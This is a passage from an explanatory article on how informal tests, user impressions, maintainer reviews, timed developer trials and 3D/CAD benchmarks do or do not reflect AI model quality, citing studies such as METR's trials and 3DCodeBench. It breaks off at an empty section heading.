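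Willison's pelican-drawing test has worked less well as a measure of general ability. For a while, more useful models tended to draw better pelicans. In April 2026, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, running on a laptop, drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) strongly doubted that the laptop model was more powerful or useful, and concluded that the loose link between pelican quality and usefulness no longer held. He had always meant the test as a joke about how absurd it is to compare these models.

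The pelican test also can't distinguish between models that all draw badly. In May 2026, Willison ran the prompt on 21 compressed versions of a small IBM model, ranging from 1.2 to 6.3 gigabytes. All the drawings were terrible, with no visible link between size and quality.

### Whether developers train for it

Once a test becomes famous, AI companies have an incentive to train their models for it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a company that did this would get caught, because anyone suspicious could ask for other animals on other vehicles. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had also denied the practice: "we do not hill climb on svg art". When the laptop model won in April, Willison tried a secret backup prompt, a flamingo on a unicycle, and the model won that test too.

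*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) turned this idea into an experiment. Seven models each drew every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, producing 1,008 drawings. An AI judge rated the animal, the vehicle and the overall scene from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd out of the 48 combinations.

Pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw, so Castillo adjusted for the difficulty of each combination and looked for companies whose models did unusually well on the famous pelican-and-bicycle one. The largest advantage, 0.35 points for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, was within the range of chance. Of 21 statistical tests, one was significant at the usual 5% level (Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles), about as many as would be expected by chance.

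The pelicans always seem to face right, which had also made people suspect that models were reproducing memorised pictures. All 21 of Castillo's pelicans on bicycles faced right, but so did 81% of all the animals on bicycles, and two other combinations reached 20 out of 21.

This makes blatant cheating unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage, since the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. It also compared each company with the average of the seven, so none would stand out if all of them had trained equally hard on pelicans. The adjustment would then attribute their extra skill to pelicans on bicycles being easy. The low raw ranking is the main evidence that this did not happen.

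Castillo's test can't detect training on SVG drawing in general, and Google is openly interested in SVG drawing. Willison (2026) notes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that Google advertised the model's better SVG animation. Jeff Dean, who leads the Gemini work, shared a video with a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car. A model that can draw all of these has learned a real skill. But as a company puts more effort into drawing, a good pelican becomes weaker evidence of its model's other abilities.

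### One try each

Many users give each model a single attempt when they test it. Suppose model A succeeds at some task 70% of the time and model B 60%, and a user tries each once. Both succeed in 42% of such trials ($0.7 \times 0.6$) and both fail in 12% ($0.3 \times 0.4$), so 54% end in a tie. A alone succeeds in 28%, and B alone in 18%. B therefore wins about 39% of the trials that don't end in a tie ($18/46$).

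If a thousand people ran this test and only those who saw a winner posted about it, there would be about 280 posts favouring A and 180 favouring B. Every post would be honest, but the 180 people who favoured B would be wrong about which model is better.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* shows how much repeating a question can change the results. Wunderlich asked each model one question, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Asked once, 11 of the 53 models got it right. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times, and only five were right every time.

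Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first try and wrong on all ten later ones. Even its one correct answer rested on a weak argument, that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the drive. GLM-4.7 failed at first and then got six out of ten right. The test comes from Opper, which sells access to models and tools for improving their answers, so it has a reason to stress unreliability, but it published the data from every run.

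Of the 53 models, 33 were wrong in all ten repeats and five were right in all ten, so one try would have been enough for most of them. A single attempt misleads mainly about the other 15, but a user can't tell from one answer which group a model belongs to. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 39% of users said they typically run a prompt again to check. A fair comparison needs more repeats when the user wants to detect a smaller difference.

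Repeating a question many times still tests a model under only one set of instructions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the same question twenty times under each of six conditions. With no other instructions, the model was never right. When instructions required it to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. Adding details about the user and the car raised this to 95%, and it reached 100% only when Jo combined every kind of instruction tested.

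### Knowing which model is which

Unlike voters on Arena, people who test models at home usually know which model wrote the answer they are reading. Two studies suggest that expectations about AI are strong and hard to shift. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles, and some believed that an AI system was adapting the task to help them, though no one received such help. Those who believed this expected to do better, and their expectation persisted after they had finished. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023) found that people expected a sham AI system to improve their performance even when the experimenters had described it negatively.

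These participants overrated AI in general. The studies don't show that a user who likes Anthropic will overrate Claude's answers, though that seems likely. Users can also misjudge a tool's effects after hours of use. METR timed programmers who thought AI tools had made them faster and found that the tools had not.

The most direct evidence here on the effect of a model's name comes from AI judges, which researchers can easily mislead. According to *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false names could completely reverse a ranking and moved preferences by up to 50 percentage points. Simple choices of the best answer shifted more than detailed ratings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels changed the scores of identical research proposals, while the true author made no significant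 difference. The labels' effect on feasibility ratings was the opposite of their effect on other ratings.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a larger comparison, found a much smaller effect. Eight AI judges ranked answers to medical questions and tended to favour their own, even with the names hidden. Revealing the names reduced this bias by about 8%. The judges were probably responding to familiar style or formatting. If people do the same, hiding the names will help less than hoped, because someone who has used Claude every day for a year may well recognise its answers.

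### The best result and the worst

A user who generates several answers and shows only the best gives the model the same advantage as a benchmark that allows several tries. If a model draws a good picture 30% of the time, the best of five will be good 83% of the time, so the model looks more reliable than a rival that succeeds half the time but gets only one try.

Showing only the best result does little harm if the user discloses the selection. Willison ran his pelican test on Claude Fable 5.2 at five effort levels, said that the picture he displayed was the best, and linked to the rest. He also reported that the run at maximum effort used up 128,000 tokens without producing a picture, which readers could not have learned from the best picture alone.

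Companies influence which reports appear first by choosing who tries a model early. Willison had preview access to GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and disclosed it both times. The most detailed accounts on release day may come from people the company picked, though that doesn't make the reviews unfair.

Failures spread online as easily as successes. The car wash question went viral in early 2026, and IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means* recounts that AI sceptics took the wrong answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent. People sometimes get it wrong too. Of the 10,000 who answered the question for Wunderlich's test, 71.5% correctly chose to drive.

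The joke reflected a real weakness. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions with similar traps, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon or to prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time. Many failures disappeared when the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the distracting details, so the models often had the knowledge but didn't use it.

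These rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it answered too easily. People who share screenshots similarly select for failures, so a viral failure can show that a type of mistake exists, but not how common it is.

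## Coding: maintainers' reviews and timed trials

Someone who tries out a model at home usually judges its answer within minutes. Professional code takes longer to judge, because colleagues must be willing to maintain it and the work should take less time than it would have without AI. The research organisation METR has studied both by asking maintainers of open-source projects to review patches from AI models and by timing programmers who worked with and without AI.

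### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR reported a study in which four active maintainers reviewed AI patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks much as they would review any contribution. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches in total, which five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They decided whether to merge each patch (add it to the project) or request changes.

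The AI patches came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs, and 265 of them had passed the tests. METR told the maintainers that humans had written some of the patches they reviewed, but not which ones. The maintainers may have guessed correctly in some cases, since AI code has recognisable patterns and the human fixes were already part of the projects. They also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

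For comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged every one of these in real life, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Two competent reviewers can disagree about the same code, and a project's standards may change over the years. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by the human one:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with a mergeable patch}}{0.68}$$

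If maintainers would merge a model's patch on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. A rate of 100% would mean that maintainers would merge the model's patches as often as the human fixes.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

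The adjustment's weak point is that it relies on only 47 human patches. The true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the average gap would be roughly 16 to 30 points, so the conclusion holds, but the figure of 24.2 is more precise than the data support.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's impossible to tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

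METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to something they could merge. When it counted patches at least 80% of the way there as successes, a bar that about 85% of the human fixes cleared, the models' scores were still only about half of what the tests implied. This suggests that the maintainers were not just rejecting good patches over trifles.

### Where the models differed

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or contained bugs, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked, but the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A script that only runs tests can't detect bad style, but it should have caught the patches that didn't fix the problem. Those patches passed anyway, which is consistent with the audits of SWE-bench Verified that found tests too weak to reject wrong patches.

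The reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which a passing patch had not solved the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on 3.7 Sonnet's merge rate, but it failed only on code quality in many tasks that 3.7 Sonnet had failed outright. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly by writing better code.

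GPT-5, the only non-Anthropic model in the study, was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The tests did not show this difference, because GPT-5 passed them about as often as Claude Opus 4.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
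| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last with a model from 2024 when ranked by the maintainers' decisions. The exact order in the last column is not very reliable, because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks and METR had to extrapolate. METR considers only the large overall drop firmly established. But the maintainers' complaints about GPT-5's code are consistent with its fall in the table.

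Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after reading the reviewer's comments. A programmer who passes such comments back to the model may end up with a good patch. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the style problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. It also used only one harness, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so GPT-5's weakness can't be used to predict how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform.

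The evidence on progress over time is much weaker. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the trend ran in the opposite direction. The study therefore does not prove that benchmarks increasingly exaggerate progress.

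### One unfair rejection in 27 tasks

METR assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, they reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a patch that they would have merged. OpenAI had earlier audited 138 tasks from the same benchmark and found that more than half had tests that were too strict or that checked for things the description left out.

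Most of the contrast probably comes from how the two organisations chose their samples. OpenAI picked tasks that one of its models had struggled with, and unfair tests are a common reason for such failures. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR did not choose them at random. They covered just three projects, which did not include Pylint or SymPy, the projects behind two of OpenAI's main examples.

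OpenAI's engineers also looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches that had failed. A patch with a real bug should fail even if the tests are also unfair. The maintainers were strict enough to reject about a third of the human fixes, so they may also have rejected some correct AI patches that the tests had wrongly failed.

Finding one case among only 27 tasks is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. METR corrected its results for a rate of 3.7% and found little change. At 19%, the gap between tests and maintainers would shrink from 24 points to about 12. METR also defended its assumption by arguing that human screening in 2024 had already removed most unfair tests, but OpenAI's audit makes that hard to rely on.

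### The 2025 trial

Maintainers can judge whether a patch is good, but not whether AI saved the programmer time. METR's first timed trial gave a reason to distrust programmers' own impressions of whether it did.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

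Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and each took about two hours. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

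Fixing the tasks before the draw matters. Earlier studies of real work had often counted lines of code or the number of patches. AI can raise these figures without getting any more done, for example by writing wordier code or splitting one job into three. Becker and colleagues instead measured the change in time for the same kind of task:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

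A negative $S$ means that AI saved time. The programmers forecast an $S$ of −24% and, after the trial, estimated −20%, but the measured value was +19%. A job that took 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with AI according to their forecasts, 80 according to their later estimates, and 119 according to the measurements.

Experts' predictions were no more accurate. Becker and colleagues offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% time saving and the specialists 38%.

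The programmers had a decent idea of which tasks would be long, and their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Each programmer did a task only once, so after finishing it with AI, they had to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

The researchers reviewed screen recordings to see how programmers spent their time. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of it writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking or cleaning up the output. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some found the work less tiring with AI, which could explain why it felt faster, though the researchers call the evidence for this unclear.

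Programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the majority who hadn't, and nobody clearly got faster over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, so unfamiliarity with the tool doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues think the setting mattered more. The programmers already knew their code extremely well, the projects were huge, and the models lacked much of the unwritten knowledge about how things were done there. The researchers caution that AI might well have saved time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

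The estimate is imprecise because only 16 programmers took part. METR's 95% interval runs from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown, so the true effect may have been tiny. The interval does exclude the 20% time saving that the programmers believed they had made.

### Programmers who would no longer work without AI

The slowdown finding applies to early 2025. METR began a second trial that August with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones took part, submitting more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

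METR (2026) published the results in February. The estimated change in task time was −18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and −4% for the new ones, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals also include no effect and a slowdown.

The trial almost certainly missed some of the largest time savings. Programmers had an even chance of having to do any task they submitted without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared going without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Others refused to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

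Suppose, for example, that AI saves a programmer 5% of the time on half of their tasks and 50% on the other half. If all the tasks are equally long, the true average saving is 27.5%. But if the programmer withholds every task with a large saving from the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully it times the work.

Agents also made working time harder to measure. Programmers could work on something else while an agent ran, and some no longer knew how many hours to report for each task. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

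In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much the missing tasks might matter. AI saved about 6% across all the tasks. It saved 12% on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Programmers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help more, although TFD gives no margins of error. When TFD assumed that half of all tasks and programmers were missing and that AI would have helped them unusually much, the estimated saving rose to 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a high figure and doesn't present 20% as a best guess.

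METR thinks AI was likely saving programmers more time by early 2026 than in its first trial, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, mentioning "material acceleration" from recent models. The measured times alone would not support that judgement, which rests heavily on what participants told METR and on the reasonable belief that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helped most.

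Another reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, calls the 2025 trial the best available evidence on AI and programmers' productivity, and says a repeat is unlikely now that AI tools are so widespread.

### What people report when nobody is timing them

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

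METR also asked respondents how much more valuable AI had made their work, because gains in speed can overstate the benefit. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project gains little if the dashboard isn't important. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI, depending on how the question was worded.

Even the survey's lower figures seem high compared with the second trial's results, which put the time saved at 4% for new participants and 18% for returning ones. But the two are not directly comparable, because the survey covered different people, newer tools and all kinds of work, including jobs that programmers had kept out of the trial. Respondents also estimated that, in March 2025, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. If they had simply done the same work faster, that would mean a 23% saving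 in time, almost exactly what programmers in the first trial believed they were saving while AI was slowing them down.

METR had doubts about the answers. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. They may also have overcorrected for that gap, or AI may help less with their work. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public results it could inspect, and METR concluded that both had overstated the gain.

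The sample probably wasn't typical either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. Still, they seem to have meant what they said, since the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, also finds that results based on people's perceptions are more positive than objective measurements. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the programmers surveyed said that AI had increased their productivity. Logs from their code editors showed that AI users were writing more code than non-users. But the number of typed characters had risen over time in both groups, and writing more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress.

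### Comparing one model with another

These trials test people's judgement of AI against no AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how people judge one model against another. None of them shows whether a buyer should choose Claude or GPT.

Programmers are likely to make similar mistakes when they compare models. A programmer who gives a task to one model has to imagine how another would have done it, just as METR's participants had to imagine working without AI. The difference in time between two good models is also probably smaller than the difference between a good model and none, which makes it harder to notice.

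But some errors may cancel out when users compare models. If every model makes work feel 40 points faster than it is, a user will overrate all of them equally and can still rank them correctly. The ranking goes wrong when users overrate one model more than another, perhaps because the first answers instantly but leaves more to clean up. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to time people working with several models and ask for their impressions of each.

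Records of real projects offer a more direct comparison. Programmers and agents propose changes to a project through pull requests, which its maintainers accept or reject. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from five products: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. No product was best at every kind of task. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rates for documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%), while Cursor had the highest for bug fixes (80.4%). Codex did consistently well across all nine kinds of task.

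The kind of task usually mattered more than the product. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. Two equally good products can therefore have different overall acceptance rates. If both match these averages, but one product's requests are 80% documentation and 20% new features and the other's are the reverse, their rates will be about 79% and 69%.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* deals with that problem by comparing products within each kind of task, but it can't correct for users choosing which product to use and what to ask of it. If cautious programmers prefer one product and tidy up its code before submitting it, the product will get credit for their work. Each product can also run different models over time, so a high acceptance rate for Cursor doesn't show which model was responsible.

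Randomly assigning models avoids the bias that can arise when people choose their own. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to do the same task, making a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

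This is much closer to what a buyer wants to know than a comparison with no AI. Hong also compared models on real work, but graded the output, whereas the pilot measured what people achieved with each model in a given time. Participants had no tasks to withhold, and nobody had to work without AI. However, chance can give one model the better programmers, and METR had warned in February that assigning people instead of tasks makes real effects harder to detect. The pilot also covered only one job, with an unusually clear measure of success. A script's running time doesn't show whether colleagues could maintain the code, so the result can't be applied to the kind of work METR's maintainers reviewed.

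*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes doing something similar for every new model. Programmers would complete about 50 tasks with the latest coding agent. Each task would take roughly an hour, and each model would cost roughly $10,000 to test. A different person would have to do each task for each model, because someone who had already solved it would be much faster.

Fifty tasks would be enough to detect only large differences. If programmers' times on the same task typically vary by a factor of two, one model would have to be about 30% slower than another for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. With three programmers per task, another option in the proposal, the threshold would fall to about 17%. Such a trial could easily confirm a gap as large as the one in METR's pilot but would usually miss a 10% difference between two leading models.

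## 3D modelling and interface design: human preference against automatic scores

A test can check whether a model's bug fix works, but visual work rarely allows such a check. Code for a 3D chair can run without errors and still produce legs that aren't attached to the seat. A chair can also look right in a picture but have its parts fused together in the file, so a designer can't edit them separately.

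### Four things to want from a 3D object

Language models usually make 3D objects by writing a script for modelling software. Blender, a program popular with artists, runs Python code that places shapes, bends surfaces and joins parts. Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) software, which defines a part by construction steps with exact dimensions.

A film-maker may care only about how an object looks, if the audience will see it briefly and from one side. A game developer also needs sound geometry, because players will walk around the object and bump into it. An engineer needs exact dimensions. Anyone who expects to revise the object needs it to be editable, so that changing the number of teeth on a gear, for example, means changing one number rather than redrawing every tooth.

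A high score on one of these qualities is weak evidence of a high score on the others. Suppose a customer orders a steel plate 100 millimetres square with a 5-millimetre hole for a pin, and the AI model makes the hole 6 millimetres wide. A common measure of geometry divides the volume that two objects share by the total volume they cover together. This plate scores 99.9% against the correct one, and few people would see the difference in a picture, but the pin would fall out of the hole.

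### Votes and image similarity in 3DCodeBench

*3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic measures match people's preferences. The benchmark covers 212 kinds of object, from bathroom sinks to lobsters. A model receives a description or four pictures of an object and must write a script that builds it in Blender from scratch, without loading other files.

One of the measures uses SigLIP-2, an AI model that turns a picture into a long list of numbers. Similar pictures produce similar lists. The benchmark's software takes pictures of the new object and of a reference object from the same four angles, and compares each pair:

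$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the lists for the two pictures, and a result of 1 means they point in the same direction. The object's score is the average over the four angles.

Visitors to a public website saw two models' objects for the same prompt and picked one, or chose "tie" or "both bad". Gao and colleagues used about 3,100 votes to score 12 models, with a method similar to Arena's. The correlation between these scores and the models' image similarity was 0.964, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers concluded that automatic measures like this can reliably substitute for costly human judgements.

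Twelve models are a small sample, but the correlation is too strong to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.87 to 0.99. It is still about 0.91 among the seven models with voter scores above 1,000, so it doesn't depend only on a few very weak models. However, all 12 came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a model with a very different style might not fit the pattern.

The scores from these votes are less precise than the correlation suggests. Each model took part in only about 500 comparisons, which implies a margin of error of roughly 30 points, so GPT-5.5, in first place with 1,163, was practically level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,147. "Both bad" counted as half a win for each side, like a tie, so a high score shows that people preferred a model's objects to its rivals', but not that they would have used them.

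A more basic limit on replacing voters with this measure is that it needs a reference object. The benchmark has one for every task, but someone who asks for a spaceship that nobody has drawn before does not. Even when there is a reference, the measure penalises a good-looking lobster for differing from the benchmark's.

### The scripts that voters never saw

The website showed only objects from scripts that had run successfully. This kept the comparison of shapes fair, but it left out script failures, which a user would notice first. The table lists the seven models that voters liked best. The last column shows results when a model whose script failed got up to two more attempts, each time given its old code and Blender's error message.

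| Model | Score from voters | Scripts that ran at first | Scripts that ran after retries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,163 | 90.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,147 | 69.8% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,119 | 47.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,074 | 86.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,039 | 54.7% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,015 | 80.4% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,006 | 91.0% | 100% |

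Gemini 3.5 Flash leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 113 points, so people should prefer its objects in about 66% of comparisons. But more than half of its scripts failed at first. If those failures counted, Gemini 3.5 Flash would win only about 35% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 would rank higher. This estimate assumes that each model gets one attempt, failures are independent, any object beats an error message, and two error messages count as a tie.

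The ranking reverses again if the user's software passes error messages back to the model. At the success rates in the last column, Gemini 3.5 Flash wins about 62% of the comparisons, assuming its repaired objects are as good as the others. Someone who pastes scripts into Blender by hand and someone who uses a coding agent could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the two models.

Most of the failures had little to do with understanding shapes. Blender 5.0 had removed or renamed commands that older versions accepted, and the models kept using the old ones. These mistakes were usually easy to fix using the error message. The first column of success rates might have been quite different on an older version of Blender.

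The similarity figure of 0.964 also leaves out failed scripts, so each model's average covers only the objects it produced, which may be the easier ones. Gao and colleagues calculated another version that counts each failure as zero, which is more useful to anyone who will run a script only once.

### Right shape, wrong part

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce industrial parts as CAD programs. Its 17,900 parts come from 106 families, such as gears, springs and brackets, and about half of the families follow published engineering standards. The models often reproduced a part's outline correctly but made mistakes in the engineering.

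One task was a coil spring. Under the German standard DIN 2095, the coils close up at both ends and the manufacturer grinds the ends flat so the spring can stand on a surface. The model identified the part as a spring and used a sensible construction method, but spaced the coils evenly throughout. In another task, a bracket with a twist in the middle came out as two brackets at right angles with no twisted section between them. A hexagonal bolt had the right body but no thread.

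Much of the difficulty came from working from images. When models answered questions about a part from four images of it, the best score was 0.587, and a model that saw only blank images could still get 0.375 by guessing. The best models reached about 0.838 when given the part's program instead. A person judging a part from images faces the same problem, because images don't include its dimensions.

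Zhang and colleagues measured editing separately. A model received a working program and an instruction such as a change of size, and the score shows how much of the distance to the correct part it covered:

$$\text{edit score} = \frac{\text{overlap after the edit} - \text{overlap before}}{1 - \text{overlap before}}$$

Overlap is the shared-volume measure from the steel plate example. If the original part overlaps the correct one by 80% and the edited part overlaps it by 95%, the edit has closed 0.15 of a 0.20 gap and scores 0.75. A model that changes nothing gets zero, however similar the two parts already were. GPT-5.3 came first with 0.865. Models had nearly mastered simple changes to one value but still struggled with edits that required several connected steps.

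Even this score compares only shapes, so it doesn't measure whether a colleague could understand the edited program. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can also miss small unwanted changes elsewhere in a part. The models they tested date from May 2026 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, but a part with the right outline can still be wrong in other ways.

### Two scores for the same scene

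*BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 223 tasks modelled on customer requests. Each result gets two scores. The first is the weighted share of the task's roughly 12 yes-or-no criteria that the result meets. The second is an AI judge's rating of visual quality, such as lighting, proportions and realism.

| Model | Requirements | Visual quality | Tasks with every requirement met |
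| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.3 | 72.6 | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.9 | 65.1 | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.7 | 60.7 | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.0 | 59.4 | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 65.9 | 55.3 | 10.3% |

The two scores put these five models in the same order, but they often differ on individual scenes. Across all 2,899 results from 13 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.63. GPT-6 Astra's work in art and animation met 89.6% of the weighted requirements but scored just 64 for visual quality.

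A sofa design shows how the disagreement arises. The customer wanted wooden legs 150 millimetres long, with small wheels underneath. Claude Opus 5 planned for the 150 millimetres to include the wheels, and built 102 millimetres of wood on 48 millimetres of wheel. It then measured 150.0 millimetres from the floor to the frame and approved its own work, although the wood was 32% too short. GPT-6 Astra's sofa scored higher for requirements, while Claude's had better lighting and scored higher for appearance. A customer who saw only pictures might well have chosen Claude's.

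Other results looked right only from certain camera angles. When asked for two people inspecting a soybean field, GPT-6 Astra cut the people out of the reference photograph and placed them on flat panels facing the camera. They looked fine from the front but vanished from the side. This would be a reasonable shortcut for a single illustration, but useless in a game or virtual tour, where the viewpoint moves.

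Another task was to model a person lying on the grass with their shoes appearing to touch a distant tower. GPT-5.6 Sol aligned the shoes with the tower to within a millionth of its chosen unit but left the body floating above the lawn. It had checked the alignment but not whether the body rested on the ground.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *3DHarnessBench*, where models had to copy 100 objects from 3DCodeBench. They scored appearance, geometry and topology separately. Topology covers how many separate pieces, holes and hollows an object has. When models worked from four pictures, GPT-5.6 Sol came second of seven for appearance and last for topology, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came sixth for appearance and first for topology.

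The models were also tested choosing their own viewpoints instead of receiving four fixed pictures. On one measure of 3D similarity, this improved five models by 5% to 16%, but made Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% worse and MiniMax M3 17% worse. Qwen3.8 Max, which had narrowly led with the fixed pictures, fell to fifth, and Claude Opus 5 rose from fourth to first.

In a follow-up with ten objects, Liu and colleagues traced much of the damage to bad screenshots. MiniMax M3 often captured the object in a poor view of the workspace. When software tidied the view before each screenshot, the model recovered nearly all of its loss on the 3D measure. A user who watched it fail might easily have concluded that it didn't understand shapes, though much of the trouble was how it used the camera.

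### How often an automated judge picks the same winner

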